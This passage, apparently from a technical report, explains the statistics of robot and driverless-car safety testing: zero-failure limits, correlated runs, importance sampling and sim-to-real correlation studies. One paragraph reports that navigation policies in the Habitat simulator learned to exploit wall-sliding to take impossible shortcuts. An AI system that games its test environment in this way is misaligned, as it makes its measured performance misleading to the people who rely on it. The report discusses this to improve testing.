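If a robot fails in a share p of runs, it passes one run with probability 1 − p. It passes n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, as long as the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't make the same outcome more likely in another. By convention, engineers often treat a result as surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence limit:

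p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the limit is close to 3/n.

| Independent runs, none failing | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| about 29,960 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Most robotics research belongs near the top of this table. Studies typically report success rates from only 20 to 40 physical trials, as Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which covers policies that act on camera images and written instructions, reports 1,115 real runs, but only five for each combination of policy, task and type of disturbance. That can be enough to compare policies across nine tasks, but a safety claim about one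 combination would rest on five runs. Even if all five succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as 45%.

The 95% confidence level means that a robot whose true failure rate is at the limit would pass the test by luck no more than one time in 20. The chance that a robot that passed is below the limit isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how likely the robot was to be safe before the test.

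Here too, the developers have to set the number of runs in advance. If they discard each failed batch of 3,000 and start again with new seeds, a robot that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 51% chance of producing a batch with no failures within 14 attempts.

A test with failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but a higher one. With one failure in 3,000 runs, the upper limit is about 0.16%. With 12 failures, the estimated rate is 0.4% and the upper limit is about 0.65%. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,400 runs if one of them fails.

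A test that allows no failures can also reject robots that meet the target. A robot that fails on average once in 20,000 runs is twice as safe as the 1-in-10,000 target, but has only a 22% chance of completing 29,960 runs without a failure. If the developers instead plan 100,000 runs and allow up to four failures, the standard of proof is at least as strict, and the same robot has a 44% chance of passing.

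### The same calculation for road miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars by treating each mile as a run. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse than human drivers, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

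Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 such cars could cover the distance in six weeks. But then 10,000 cars would be on public roads before anyone had shown that they were safe enough.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles for two harder goals, and for injuries and crashes as well as deaths.

| Goal, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
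|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than that of human drivers, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate like that of human drivers to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below that of human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row follows from the fact that precision depends on the number of failures, not directly on the number of miles. An estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 failures of any kind, or (1.96/0.2)². At the human rate, it takes 8.8 billion miles to observe 96 deaths. The warehouse robot fails in 0.4% of runs, so observing 96 failures takes 24,000 runs, eight times the present suite.

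Small improvements are the hardest to demonstrate. If the cars were 5% safer than people instead of 20%, the number of miles needed would rise from 11 billion to 215 billion.

Kalra and Paddock acknowledge that even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the human rate is known exactly. Many crashes go unreported, and the death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't prove safety by test driving alone, and they list simulation as one method that could supplement it.

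Simulation makes each mile cheaper, but it doesn't by itself reduce the number of miles.

### Runs that share a scenario

The 0.1% limit for the warehouse suite assumes 3,000 independent runs. If the 50 repeats of each scenario were exact replays, the developers would have only 60 independent results, and the limit would be 4.9%.

In the actual suite, each seed changes the details of the run, but all 50 runs take place in the same aisle, beside the same rack, with the same lighting. If the rack's shadow causes the policy to make errors, many of the runs may fail for that same reason.

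Statisticians describe this similarity with a number called the intraclass correlation, written ρ. It is 0 if runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different ones, and 1 if they always have the same outcome. With m runs per scenario, a common approximation for the number of independent runs that the suite is worth is:

effective number = total runs / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 50 runs per scenario and a ρ of only 0.1, the 3,000 runs give about as much information as 508 independent runs. The upper limit is then 0.6%, six times the 0.1% that the developers might have claimed.

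Testers can't measure ρ from a suite without failures, since every outcome is the same. They could instead look at how close the robot came to the worker in each run. If that distance barely changes between seeds but differs a lot between scenarios, extra seeds add little information. This is only a guide, because distances can be correlated differently from failures.

How much it matters that runs share scenarios also depends on the claim. If the developers claim only that the robot's average failure rate across these 60 scenarios is below 0.1%, then 3,000 runs with independent seeds support it. But a customer wants to know how the robot will do in warehouses in general, and the 60 scenarios are only a sample of the situations it will meet there. Suppose the policy has a blind spot that matters in 3% of those situations. Even if the developers had picked their scenarios at random, there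 would be a 16% chance (0.97^60) that none of the 60 included such a situation, and running more seeds on the same scenarios wouldn't reduce that chance.

The average can also hide a high failure rate in one scenario. Each scenario has only 50 runs, so even with no failures, the upper limit on its failure rate is 5.8%.

When some runs fail, a simple precaution is to calculate one failure rate per scenario and treat the 60 rates as the data. If 12 failures occur in 12 different scenarios, the standard error of the 0.4% estimate, which measures how far such estimates typically are from the true value, is about 0.1 percentage points. If all 12 occur in one scenario, it is 0.4 percentage points, as large as the estimate itself, because the estimate then depends almost entirely on whether the developers happened to include that scenario.

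Badithela and colleagues took this precaution in one of their robot-arm experiments. They tried each of 60 objects in five starting positions and averaged the five scores into one result, so 300 physical attempts counted as 60 results.

Developers can therefore often learn more from new scenarios than from new seeds. *ManiGuard*, the set of household tasks, spreads its 3,000 runs over 1,000 scenes. Even if all the runs of a scene had the same outcome, the upper limit on the failure rate after no failures would be 0.3% instead of 4.9%.

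### Comparing two policies on the same cases

Developers often need to know only whether a new policy is safer than the old one, and they can learn more about this from the same number of runs by testing both policies on the same cases. Suppose they run both on 1,000 independent test cases. The old policy fails 30 and the new one fails 20. These counts each include the same 15 cases, which both policies fail.

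| | New policy passes | New policy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy passes | 965 | 5 |
| Old policy fails | 15 | 15 |

The 965 cases that both policies pass and the 15 that both fail can't show which is better. That leaves 20 cases on which they differ, and the new policy passes 15 of them. If the policies were equally good, each of the 20 would be like a fair coin toss, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5, in either direction, would be 4%. This is the p-value from McNemar's exact test for paired results.

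If the developers ignored the pairing and compared 30 failures in 1,000 with 20 in 1,000, a standard test would give a p-value of 0.15, and they might conclude that the new policy was no better. An unpaired test has to allow for the chance that one policy got harder cases, which pairing rules out. Without pairing, they would need about 2,450 cases for each policy to estimate the difference as precisely.

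The paired test doesn't excuse the five new failures, and an engineer should replay all of them before release.

The pairing is also less informative if outcomes vary between reruns. The developers can check for this by running the old policy twice on the same cases with different policy seeds. If those two runs differ on 20 cases, a 20-case difference between the old and new policies is weaker evidence of a real change. And if the 15 cases that improved all come from one scenario, they can't be treated as independent coin tosses.

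Testing many updates also makes it more likely that one will look better by chance. Li and colleagues tried twelve updates on their second planner. If all twelve were exactly as safe as the old policy and the tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one showed a difference with a p-value below 0.05. Developers can require a smaller p-value when they compare many updates, or test the chosen update again on new cases.

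### Oversampling rare dangers

Most encounters between a robot and a worker are uneventful, so a realistic mix of scenarios wastes most of its runs. If, for example, a worker steps out suddenly in 1 of every 1,000 real encounters, a realistic set of 10,000 simulated encounters would include only about ten sudden step-outs.

The developers can instead make half of the 10,000 runs sudden step-outs. Say the robot fails in 100 of those 5,000, and in none of the 5,000 ordinary runs. The raw failure rate is 1%, but that applies to a warehouse where workers jump out half the time. To correct it, the developers multiply each failure by a weight:

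weight = p(x) / q(x)

Here p(x) is how often a case like x occurs in real use, and q(x) is how often it occurs in the test. For a sudden step-out, the weight is 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failures' weights divided by the total number of runs, which is 100 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 2 in 100,000. If the test had included cases in realistic proportions, the developers would have needed about five million runs to see 100 such failures.

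The estimate of 2 in 100,000 is precise for step-outs but is weak evidence about everything else. After 5,000 ordinary runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary encounters is still 6 in 10,000, thirty times the estimate. A single failure in those runs, with a weight of about 2, would have added 2 in 10,000 to the estimate, ten times its present value. To bring that limit down to 2 in 100,000, the developers would need about 150,000 ordinary runs without a failure. Oversampling therefore works best when they already know which encounters are dangerous.

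The real-world proportions also have to be right. If workers actually step out suddenly in 1 of every 200 encounters, the estimate rises to 1 in 10,000, even though the robot behaves the same in the simulator.

### Learning which cases to oversample

The general method is called importance sampling. Researchers had already used it to test cars in simple lane changes and car-following. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied it to complete driving systems, including one that steers from camera images. The paper's software also learned which cases to oversample.

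The simulation had six cars on about two kilometres of motorway in California. Models of how people normally drive there, trained on video recordings of the traffic, provided p(x), a distribution over the cars' starting positions, angles and speeds and over the other drivers' behaviour. A run counted as dangerous if the smallest time to collision fell below a threshold.

The software then searched for a good q(x) with the cross-entropy method, which runs a batch of cases, picks out the most dangerous few per cent, shifts the sampling towards cases like those, and repeats. In the resulting traffic, other cars boxed in the test car, and the cars behind it started 20% faster. This sampling produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as ordinary sampling, depending on the threshold and the driving system.

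That gain doesn't count the runs used in the search. For the driving system without cameras, the search took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs, or 500,000 runs. At the strictest threshold, 100,000 further runs gave an estimate of 20 dangerous runs per million with a standard error of 9 per million, while 100,000 ordinary runs gave a standard error of 14 per million. These errors imply that about 250,000 ordinary runs would have matched the smaller error, half as many as the search used. The search is worthwhile when the gain is larger or when developers can reuse the result. For the camera-based system, whose simulations ran about 15 times slower, the team used only 20,000 runs for the search.

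The search also tends to produce whatever events its measure of danger scores highest. O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the centre of the car, which made sideswipes score as more dangerous than head-on or rear-end crashes, so the search produced many sideswipes.

The estimated probability is meaningful only if the model of normal traffic is accurate. Even with a poor model, the search can find dangerous cases for engineers to fix.

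### Training the traffic to cause crashes

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to control the surrounding cars during the run. The cars mostly drive as they do in recorded traffic, but at selected moments the network gives one of them a chance of making a dangerous move, such as cutting in. The test records the probability of each such move both in natural traffic and under the network's control, so it can still weight every crash correctly.

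The network learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself according to a reward. Crashes are so rare in normal traffic that almost all the training data contains no information about them. Feng's team therefore kept only the moments when a crash could happen soon and joined them together. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes, which it had failed to do when trained on the full data.

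The team first tested a simulated driverless car on a 400-metre stretch of two-lane motorway. It crashed 1.58 times in 10 million tests in natural traffic, and 3.21 times in 1,000 in the trained traffic. Estimating the crash rate to a set precision took an average of 91,000 tests in the trained traffic, after weighting the results, and 190 million in natural traffic, about 2,100 times as many. At the natural rate, 190 million tests would include only about 30 crashes. The team also ran a real car on two test tracks, where it responded to virtual traffic.

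Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that they average out to the same value as tests in their simulated natural traffic. The claim doesn't cover whether that traffic matches a real road. Their comparison with natural traffic also rests on few crashes, since 234 million natural tests would contain only about 37 at the natural crash rate. That is enough to determine the rate only to within about a third, so a smaller bias in the faster method could go unnoticed.

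Other researchers have extended both approaches. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) and *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) build on importance sampling, and the second uses deep learning for scenarios with many uncertain parameters. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to adapt the test environment.

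After developers retrain a policy, a sampler tuned to the old version may still concentrate on workers who step out from the left, where the old policy was weak. If the new policy is weak on the right, the test will seldom include its failures, and each one it does include will carry a large weight. The estimate can still be right on average over many repetitions of the test, but any single repetition is likely to miss the problem or exaggerate it. If the sampler never includes workers from the right, weighting cannot correct the estimate.

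### Combining simulated and physical trials

The methods so far estimate a failure rate inside the simulator. To estimate the real one, developers can run a small random sample of cases in both settings, measure the average difference, and add it to the simulated failure rate:

estimated real rate = simulated rate + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs

Suppose 60 of 3,000 independent simulated runs fail, or 2%. The developers stage another 100 cases from the same mix both in the simulator and on a real robot with a dummy worker. The real robot fails five cases, and the simulated one fails two of those five and no others. The simulator has missed three failures in 100 cases, so the combined estimate is 2% + 3% = 5%.

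The real trials alone also give 5%, with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. The combined estimate has a standard error of 1.7 points. Matching that without the simulator would take about 160 real trials, so simulation has saved the developers about 60 physical trials.

Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 pairs, so even a million simulated runs would leave the standard error at 1.7 points.

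The benefit depends on the simulator failing the same cases as the real robot. If its two failures had been on cases that the real robot passed, the estimate would still be 5%, but its standard error would be 2.6 points, larger than with the real results alone. Combining the results helps only when the differences between the real and simulated results vary less than the real results do.

These standard errors come from a normal approximation, which is rough with so few failures. It breaks down if all 100 pairs agree, because the calculated uncertainty of the correction is then zero. By the formula for clean runs, the real robot could still fail up to 3% of the cases the simulator passes. Ruling out missed failures at a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 pairs, which is as many physical trials as would be needed without a simulator.

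SureSim, Badithela and colleagues' version of the method, finds a confidence interval without using the normal approximation. It tests each possible value of the average score with an imaginary gambler who bets against that value, trial by trial. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching ten times the starting money. SureSim rejects every value against which the gambler reaches that amount, and the remaining values form a 90% confidence interval. The guarantee holds for any number of trials, provided the cases are a random sample from the mix in question.

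Researchers tested SureSim with a robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They used software to build a three-dimensional model of each object from a single photograph. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they measured how well it handled other objects. Scores ran from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success. Because a shift of a few millimetres can change the outcome of a grasp, they ran the simulation from 20 slightly different positions for each real one and averaged the scores.

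With 60 objects tested both physically and in simulation, and 700 more tested only in simulation, the confidence interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. SureSim reached that width with over 25% fewer physical trials than the team would have needed without simulation. For a second policy, which had learned to handle seven objects, the reduction was over 20%.

In another test of the second policy, the team left out the hardest starting position. The policy's average real score rose to 0.98, the correlation between real and simulated scores fell to about −0.05, and SureSim no longer reduced the number of real runs needed. This is discouraging for safety testing because a robot that is nearly ready to work around people should also succeed almost every time. The reductions came from policies with average real scores of 0.25 and 0.83. An interval 0.16 wide is also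 far too broad to support a claim about rare injuries.

The extra simulated objects may also not have come from the same mix as the real ones. The team had no models of thousands of real objects, so they took the extra objects from an existing collection. In the test where SureSim saved over 20%, the second policy's average simulated score was 0.82 on copies of the real objects and 0.77 on the extra ones, so the extra objects may have been harder. A correction measured on one set may be wrong for the other. The warehouse developers can avoid this by choosing the cases for physical trials at random from the simulated suite. Fremont and colleagues' seven track cases wouldn't be suitable because they were picked by hand.

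## Does a safe result in simulation hold in reality?

A simulation can correctly show which policy is safer but give the wrong failure rate for each. Even when the ranking and failure rates are correct, the simulated robot may fail for different reasons from the real one. The warehouse developers need a correct ranking to choose between two versions of their policy, and a correct failure rate before they let the better version work near people. To repair the policy, an engineer needs the simulated failures to have the same causes as the real ones.

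Researchers have mostly checked whether rankings from simulation hold in reality, usually rankings of how well robot arms complete tasks. The results are encouraging but support only part of a safety claim.

### Correlation and ranking errors

To check a simulator, researchers run several policies both in it and on real robots, then compare the two sets of scores. The Pearson correlation, r, measures how close the pairs of scores lie to a straight line:

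r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ is the real score of policy i, yᵢ is its simulated score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The correlation r is 1 if the pairs lie exactly on a rising line and 0 if they have no linear trend.

A simulator's scores can correlate strongly with real scores (a high r) and still put two similar policies in the wrong order. Researchers therefore also report the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, they find the others that the simulator ranks wrongly against it and take the largest difference between its real score and theirs, or zero if there are none. The MMRV is the average of these values, so a perfect ranking scores 0.

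Suppose three versions of the warehouse policy fail in 1%, 4% and 10% of real runs, and the simulator ranks the last two in the wrong order. The 1% version has no ranking error. The other two each have an error of 6 percentage points, the difference between their real failure rates. The MMRV is the average of the three errors, (0 + 6 + 6)/3, or 4 percentage points, usually written as 0.04.

Now suppose the simulator gives failure rates of 0.1%, 0.4% and 1%, each a tenth of the real rate. It still scores perfectly on both measures, with an r of 1 and an MMRV of 0. Developers who accepted any simulated failure rate up to 1% would release all three versions, including the one that fails in 10% of its real runs.

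The MMRV is also a weak check when failures are rare. If the three versions failed 1, 4 and 10 times in 10,000 real runs, a simulator that reversed their order would have an MMRV of only 0.0008. The correlation would be negative, so it helps to report both.

A high correlation from very few policies is weak evidence that a simulator predicts real results. If scores are normally distributed, a simulator whose scores are unrelated to real results would reach an r of 0.9 or more about one time in seven with three policies, and about one time in fifty with five.

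### Robots that slid along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, an early comparison of simulated and real results, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) ran the same indoor navigation policies in a simulator called Habitat and on a real wheeled robot. In Habitat, a robot that hit a wall slid along it instead of stopping, and the policies had learned to use this to take shortcuts that were impossible in a real building. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18, but it rose to 0.84 after the team adjusted the simulator, including turning off the sliding.

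Brooks warned about this problem in 1991, when he discussed programs evolved in simulation. It is also a concern for safety testing, because the simulator rewarded policies for running into things.

SIMPLER, described in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), applied the same kind of check to robot arms. To make the simulated images look real, its developers placed a photograph of the real scene behind the simulated arm and objects. The photograph is correct only from the position where it was taken. Many newer policies also use a camera on the robot's wrist, which moves with the arm, so the background must be correct from every position the camera reaches.

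### Scanning a real scene

*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) solved the moving-camera problem with Gaussian splatting. A user films the scene for a few minutes. Software then represents the scene as many small, coloured, partly transparent discs and adjusts them until the images they produce match the video. The finished model can show the scene from any angle and provides the surfaces that the physics software needs. A new test scene takes about 20 minutes of human work.

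The team built simulated copies of six real scenes at two institutions, with tasks such as putting food in a bowl. In each scene, they ran every policy 20 times on the real robot and 50 times in simulation, and scored partial progress as well as complete success. The correlation between real and simulated results averaged 0.9, and the lowest in any scene was 0.81. The results also had a correlation of 0.98 with scores from RoboArena, the physical trials at seven institutions.

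LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark whose scenes don't copy particular real ones, was a much worse predictor of real performance in the same study. Nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% on it, although their real performance ranged from poor to good.

Jain and colleagues also looked for the cause of the remaining reality gap by mixing real and simulated parts in the same run. One policy's performance didn't drop when it saw real camera images while the arm followed simulated movements, but it fell by about 25% across three tasks when the policy saw simulated images while the real arm moved. So for these tasks, small errors in lighting and shadow mattered more than errors in the physics.

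A safe result in simulation may not hold when a real robot runs into a person. The simulator used default settings for contact between objects, and users could estimate the objects' weights. These settings and estimates may be accurate enough to predict whether an arm can lift a cup, but they could give a badly wrong force when the arm hits someone's hand.

### Adapting the policy to the simulator

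The correlation of 0.9 depends on extra training before the simulated tests. Jain and colleagues trained every policy for another 1,000 steps on a mixture of 90% real and 10% simulated data. The simulated data came from about 350 demonstrations in 15 other scenes, so the policies didn't practise the test tasks. Without this training, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately.

The extra training is a problem for a safety test because it changes the policy being tested. Retraining made Li and colleagues' driving planner much worse until they mixed in old data. The PolaRiS mixture is mostly old data, so the risk may be small. Still, developers who adapt a policy for the simulator should either release the adapted version or check on a real robot that the two versions behave alike.

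In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested policies without adapting them to simulated images. Their software builds a scene from a single video, and an AI model estimates each object's weight and friction. An operator then spends a few minutes adjusting the result. The team tested up to five policies on each of seven tasks, with 25 real runs per policy on each task. The average correlation was 0.911, and the average MMRV was 0.018.

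They also rebuilt their scenes in PolaRiS and ran the same unadapted policies there. The correlation between real and simulated scores averaged about 0.31 across six tasks. They couldn't calculate it for the seventh because every policy scored zero in PolaRiS. For the task of putting a cup in a bowl, the correlation was −0.40, so policies that did better on the real robot tended to do worse in the simulator.

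Both teams found that PolaRiS works poorly with unadapted policies, so this finding conflicts less with the original PolaRiS result than it seems to. Ranawaka and colleagues did try one policy that the PolaRiS team had already adapted, and it succeeded more often, but they excluded it from the comparison because they were studying unadapted policies. They therefore showed that SimFoundry needs less preparation in their scenes, but not that it predicts better than PolaRiS does when developers use PolaRiS as intended. They also built the PolaRiS scenes themselves and set the camera by hand, so an independent team could get a different result.

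Skipping the adaptation is an advantage for safety testing because the developers can then test exactly the policy they plan to release.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* found that adapting five policies with a little extra training on simulated examples raised their average correlation from 0.785 to 0.878 in a simulator called REALM. Using 10 examples per task worked better than using 5 or 20. With 20, the simulator predicted the policies' weaknesses less accurately than with no adaptation, probably because the policies had been fitted too closely to the simulated tasks. Developers can't tell which amount is right without real results to compare, so they still need physical trials.

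### Good rankings with wrong rates

SimFoundry also shows that simulated failure rates can be far off even when the ranking is good. On the four easier tasks, such as putting a marker in a cup, the simulated success rate differed from the real one by an average of 9 percentage points. On the three harder tasks, such as opening a bin, throwing a cup away and closing the bin, the average difference was 36 points. Yet the average correlation was almost the same, at 0.92 for the easier tasks and 0.90 for the harder ones.

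The clearest example is a task in which the arm puts a bowl on a plate and a cup in the bowl.

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 100% | 34% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 64% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% |

The correlation between simulated and real results is 0.88, and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) is 0, which means the simulation ranked the policies in the same order as the real runs. But the success rates can still differ widely: π0 succeeded in all 25 real runs and failed in two-thirds of the simulated ones.

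On the harder tasks, the simulator never gave a higher success rate than the real robot. Developers can't treat this as a safety margin, because the simulated rate was sometimes higher than the real one on the easier tasks. When the task was to clear a table, one policy succeeded in 28% of simulated runs and only 8% of real ones. Low simulated success can also hide unsafe behaviour, as with Google DeepMind's video simulator.

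Ranawaka and colleagues raised the correlation on the three harder tasks from 0.90 to 0.95 by starting the simulated runs with part of the task already done, for example with a drawer open. They still compared these runs with real runs of the whole task, so the higher correlation doesn't mean that the simulator had become more accurate. Starting partway through a task can, however, help engineers find which step causes trouble.

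The objects in the real and simulated runs started within the same ranges of positions but not always in the same places, so the runs weren't exact pairs. The team chose this so that the results wouldn't depend on a few particular positions. It's a reasonable way to compare averages, but it can't show whether the simulated robot fails in the same cases as the real one, which determines how many physical trials a combined estimate saves.

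### Soft objects

The tasks so far mostly involved rigid objects, but people and their clothes are soft. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested robot arms on packing a plush toy in a box, threading a rope through a clip and pushing a rigid block. They modelled each object as many small masses joined by springs. Software adjusted the springs until the model moved like the real object in a video of someone handling it.

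The team also corrected the colours of the scanned scenes, because the phone used to film them recorded colours differently from the robot's cameras. They started real and simulated runs from the same set of positions, with a live overlay to help the operator place each object.

Zhang and colleagues report a strong correlation between real and simulated success, without adapting any policy to the simulator. They compared four types of policy, each at several stages of training. Policies from early in training are often much worse than finished ones, and a wide spread of scores makes a high correlation easier to reach. Developers close to a release face a harder comparison, between two versions that both succeed almost every time, and SureSim's simulated scores stopped helping in that situation.

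### Rankings from generated video

Jeon and colleagues report the highest correlation, 0.989. They started their video simulator from the first camera images of RoboArena's real trials, ran eight policies in it, and compared the scores with RoboArena's ranking.

GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, scored the generated videos from 0 to 5. The team instructed it to check the wrist camera view for video errors, such as a vanishing object, and to judge progress from the two fixed cameras. A policy could then get credit for what it had done before the video went wrong. When the team counted only complete successes, the rank correlation between the two rankings fell slightly, from 0.970 to 0.922.

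Partial credit is fair for comparing skill but doesn't work for a safety limit, because a robot either touched the person or didn't. If the person's hand vanishes from the video just before the gripper reaches it, nobody can tell whether the run was safe. A tester would have to count and report such runs separately.

Jeon and colleagues also used an image editor to move the starting scenes into places such as an operating theatre, a mine tunnel and a spacecraft. The scores in these scenes had a correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena ranking, which the team takes as a sign that the simulator could be used to test robots before they go to such places. But the RoboArena trials took place in ordinary surroundings, and no robot ran in a real mine. The result shows that the ranking stayed much the same when the background changed. A simulator in which the background had no effect would also have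 produced a high correlation, even if darkness and dust would make some policies much worse in a real mine.

### What each coefficient rests on

| Study | Policies | Tasks or scenes | Real runs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues (PolaRiS) | 4 or 5 | 6 | 20 per policy and scene, so 480 to 600 | 0.9 on average, after adaptation |
| Ranawaka and colleagues (SimFoundry) | 3 on three tasks, 5 on four | 7 | 25 per policy and task, so 725 | 0.911 on average |
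| Jeon and colleagues (RoboWorld) | 8 | RoboArena's varied tasks | RoboArena's existing trials | 0.989 |
| *A Practical Recipe* (REALM) | 5 | 9 | 1,115 | 0.785 on average, 0.878 after adaptation |

The PolaRiS entry gives a range because the description of the experiment names four policies and the table of settings lists five.

Even with hundreds of real runs, each graph has only one point per policy, so every coefficient here is based on three to eight points. Each point is also uncertain, since a policy with a true success rate of 80% will often score anywhere from 70% to 90% in 20 runs.

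All of these studies also include versions of the policies π0 or π0.5, made by the company Physical Intelligence, so they don't show how well the simulators would rank policies of a very different kind. That matters to a company with its own policy, since the simulated images may impair that policy's performance more than π0.5's.

### Do policies fail for the same reasons?

*A Practical Recipe* is the most useful of these studies for understanding how policies fail. It compared four kinds of change to a task: different lighting or image quality, a different layout, a reworded instruction, and an unfamiliar object to handle. For each policy, it scaled the drop in success so that the least harmful change scored 0 and the most harmful scored 1.

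| | Appearance | Layout | Instruction | Unfamiliar object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | Not tested |

REALM correctly ranked the four changes by how much trouble they caused the real robot. VLA-Arena, another simulated benchmark, ranked layout changes as the main weakness, but unfamiliar objects caused the real robot the most trouble. Developers who relied on VLA-Arena could spend months training their robot to handle rearranged tables without fixing its worst weakness.

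But the scaling hides how often the policy fails. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90%, 88%, 86% and 80% of real runs under the four changes, and in 50%, 40%, 30% and 0% of simulated runs. Both sets scale to 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, so the simulator would match the real robot perfectly on this measure.

A similar profile also doesn't prove that the failures have the same causes. A real arm might miss an unfamiliar object because its estimate of the shape is wrong, while the simulated one misses because the object looks artificial. To find out, engineers have to compare individual runs, as Fremont and colleagues did when they looked for the causes of their unsafe track runs.

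### The missing evidence on safety

All five recent studies measure how well robot arms complete tasks. Their main results don't include how often an arm touched a person, how hard it pressed, or how close it came. A simulator that predicts task success well may still predict these safety measures badly, because a robot can do something dangerous while completing its task. This happened in some successful *ManiGuard* runs.

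Contact force shows how the two can come apart. In a simple model where a moving arm presses against a spring, the peak force is:

peak force = speed × √(mass × stiffness)

Simulators often soften contacts to keep the calculation stable. If the simulated surfaces are a quarter as stiff as the real ones, a blow to the hand is half as hard in simulation as it would be in reality. The success rates can still agree, because the arm may put the cup on the coaster in both settings.

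There seem to be few published cases that pair a simulated safety failure with a real one. Fremont and colleagues' track runs, Google DeepMind's rebuilt scenes and Waymo's track checks are useful, but each covers only a few situations.

Developers of drones or driver-assistance systems can't apply a coefficient measured on an arm that stacks dishes. A gust round the corner of a building may change a drone's distance from a person, and a car's stopping distance depends on its tyres and the road. None of the arm studies tested a simulator's wind or tyres. These developers need paired results from simulation and reality for their own machines, in the conditions where the machines will work.

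The warehouse developers could compare simulated and real results by using a dummy on a motorised platform. They would run the same test cases in simulation and in reality, recording the verdict and the smallest distance between robot and dummy each time. The distance is informative even in the many runs where nothing goes wrong.

Suppose the real distances are 5 centimetres shorter than the simulated ones on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The robot has to stay 50 centimetres away when it is moving fast. If it passes at 60 centimetres in the simulator, the expected real distance is 55, and there is about a 31% chance that it is below 50. If it passes at 80 centimetres, the chance is about 0.6%. The developers could then repeat the close passes in physical tests and rely more on the simulator for the others.

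This calculation assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution, which may be badly wrong for the most dangerous cases. In one of Fremont and colleagues' test cases, the real car came nearly 4 metres closer to the pedestrian than the simulated one. If a real robot fails to notice someone whom the simulated robot saw, the error can be far larger than in any ordinary run. The developers therefore also need to run physical tests on a random sample of the scenarios that the simulated robot passed comfortably.

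### Asking several simulators

Running the same policies in several simulators is another way to look for simulator errors. *A Practical Recipe* did this with robot arms, and the three simulators often gave different results. Five policies make ten pairs, and the table shows how many pairs each simulator put in the same order as tests on the real robot. The last column, calculated from the published rankings, shows how many would match if each pair were ordered by majority vote across the simulators.

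| Kind of change | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Layout | 8 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Instruction | 10 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Total out of 30 | 23 | 20 | 23 | 23 |

VLA-Arena ranked every pair correctly when the instructions changed, but did no better than chance when the appearance changed. No simulator was best for every kind of change. The vote matched the two better simulators overall and never did as badly as the worst one, which helps a developer who doesn't know in advance which simulator to trust. But it never beat the best simulator for any kind of change.

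A vote between simulators works much better if their errors are independent. Suppose each of three simulators misses 10% of the cases in which the real robot would hit the worker. If the misses are independent, a majority vote misses only 2.8%. If the developers instead treat a case as dangerous whenever any of the three simulators predicts a collision, they miss only 0.1% but get more false alarms. If each simulator wrongly predicts a collision in 5% of safe cases, about 14% of safe cases would be treated as dangerous.

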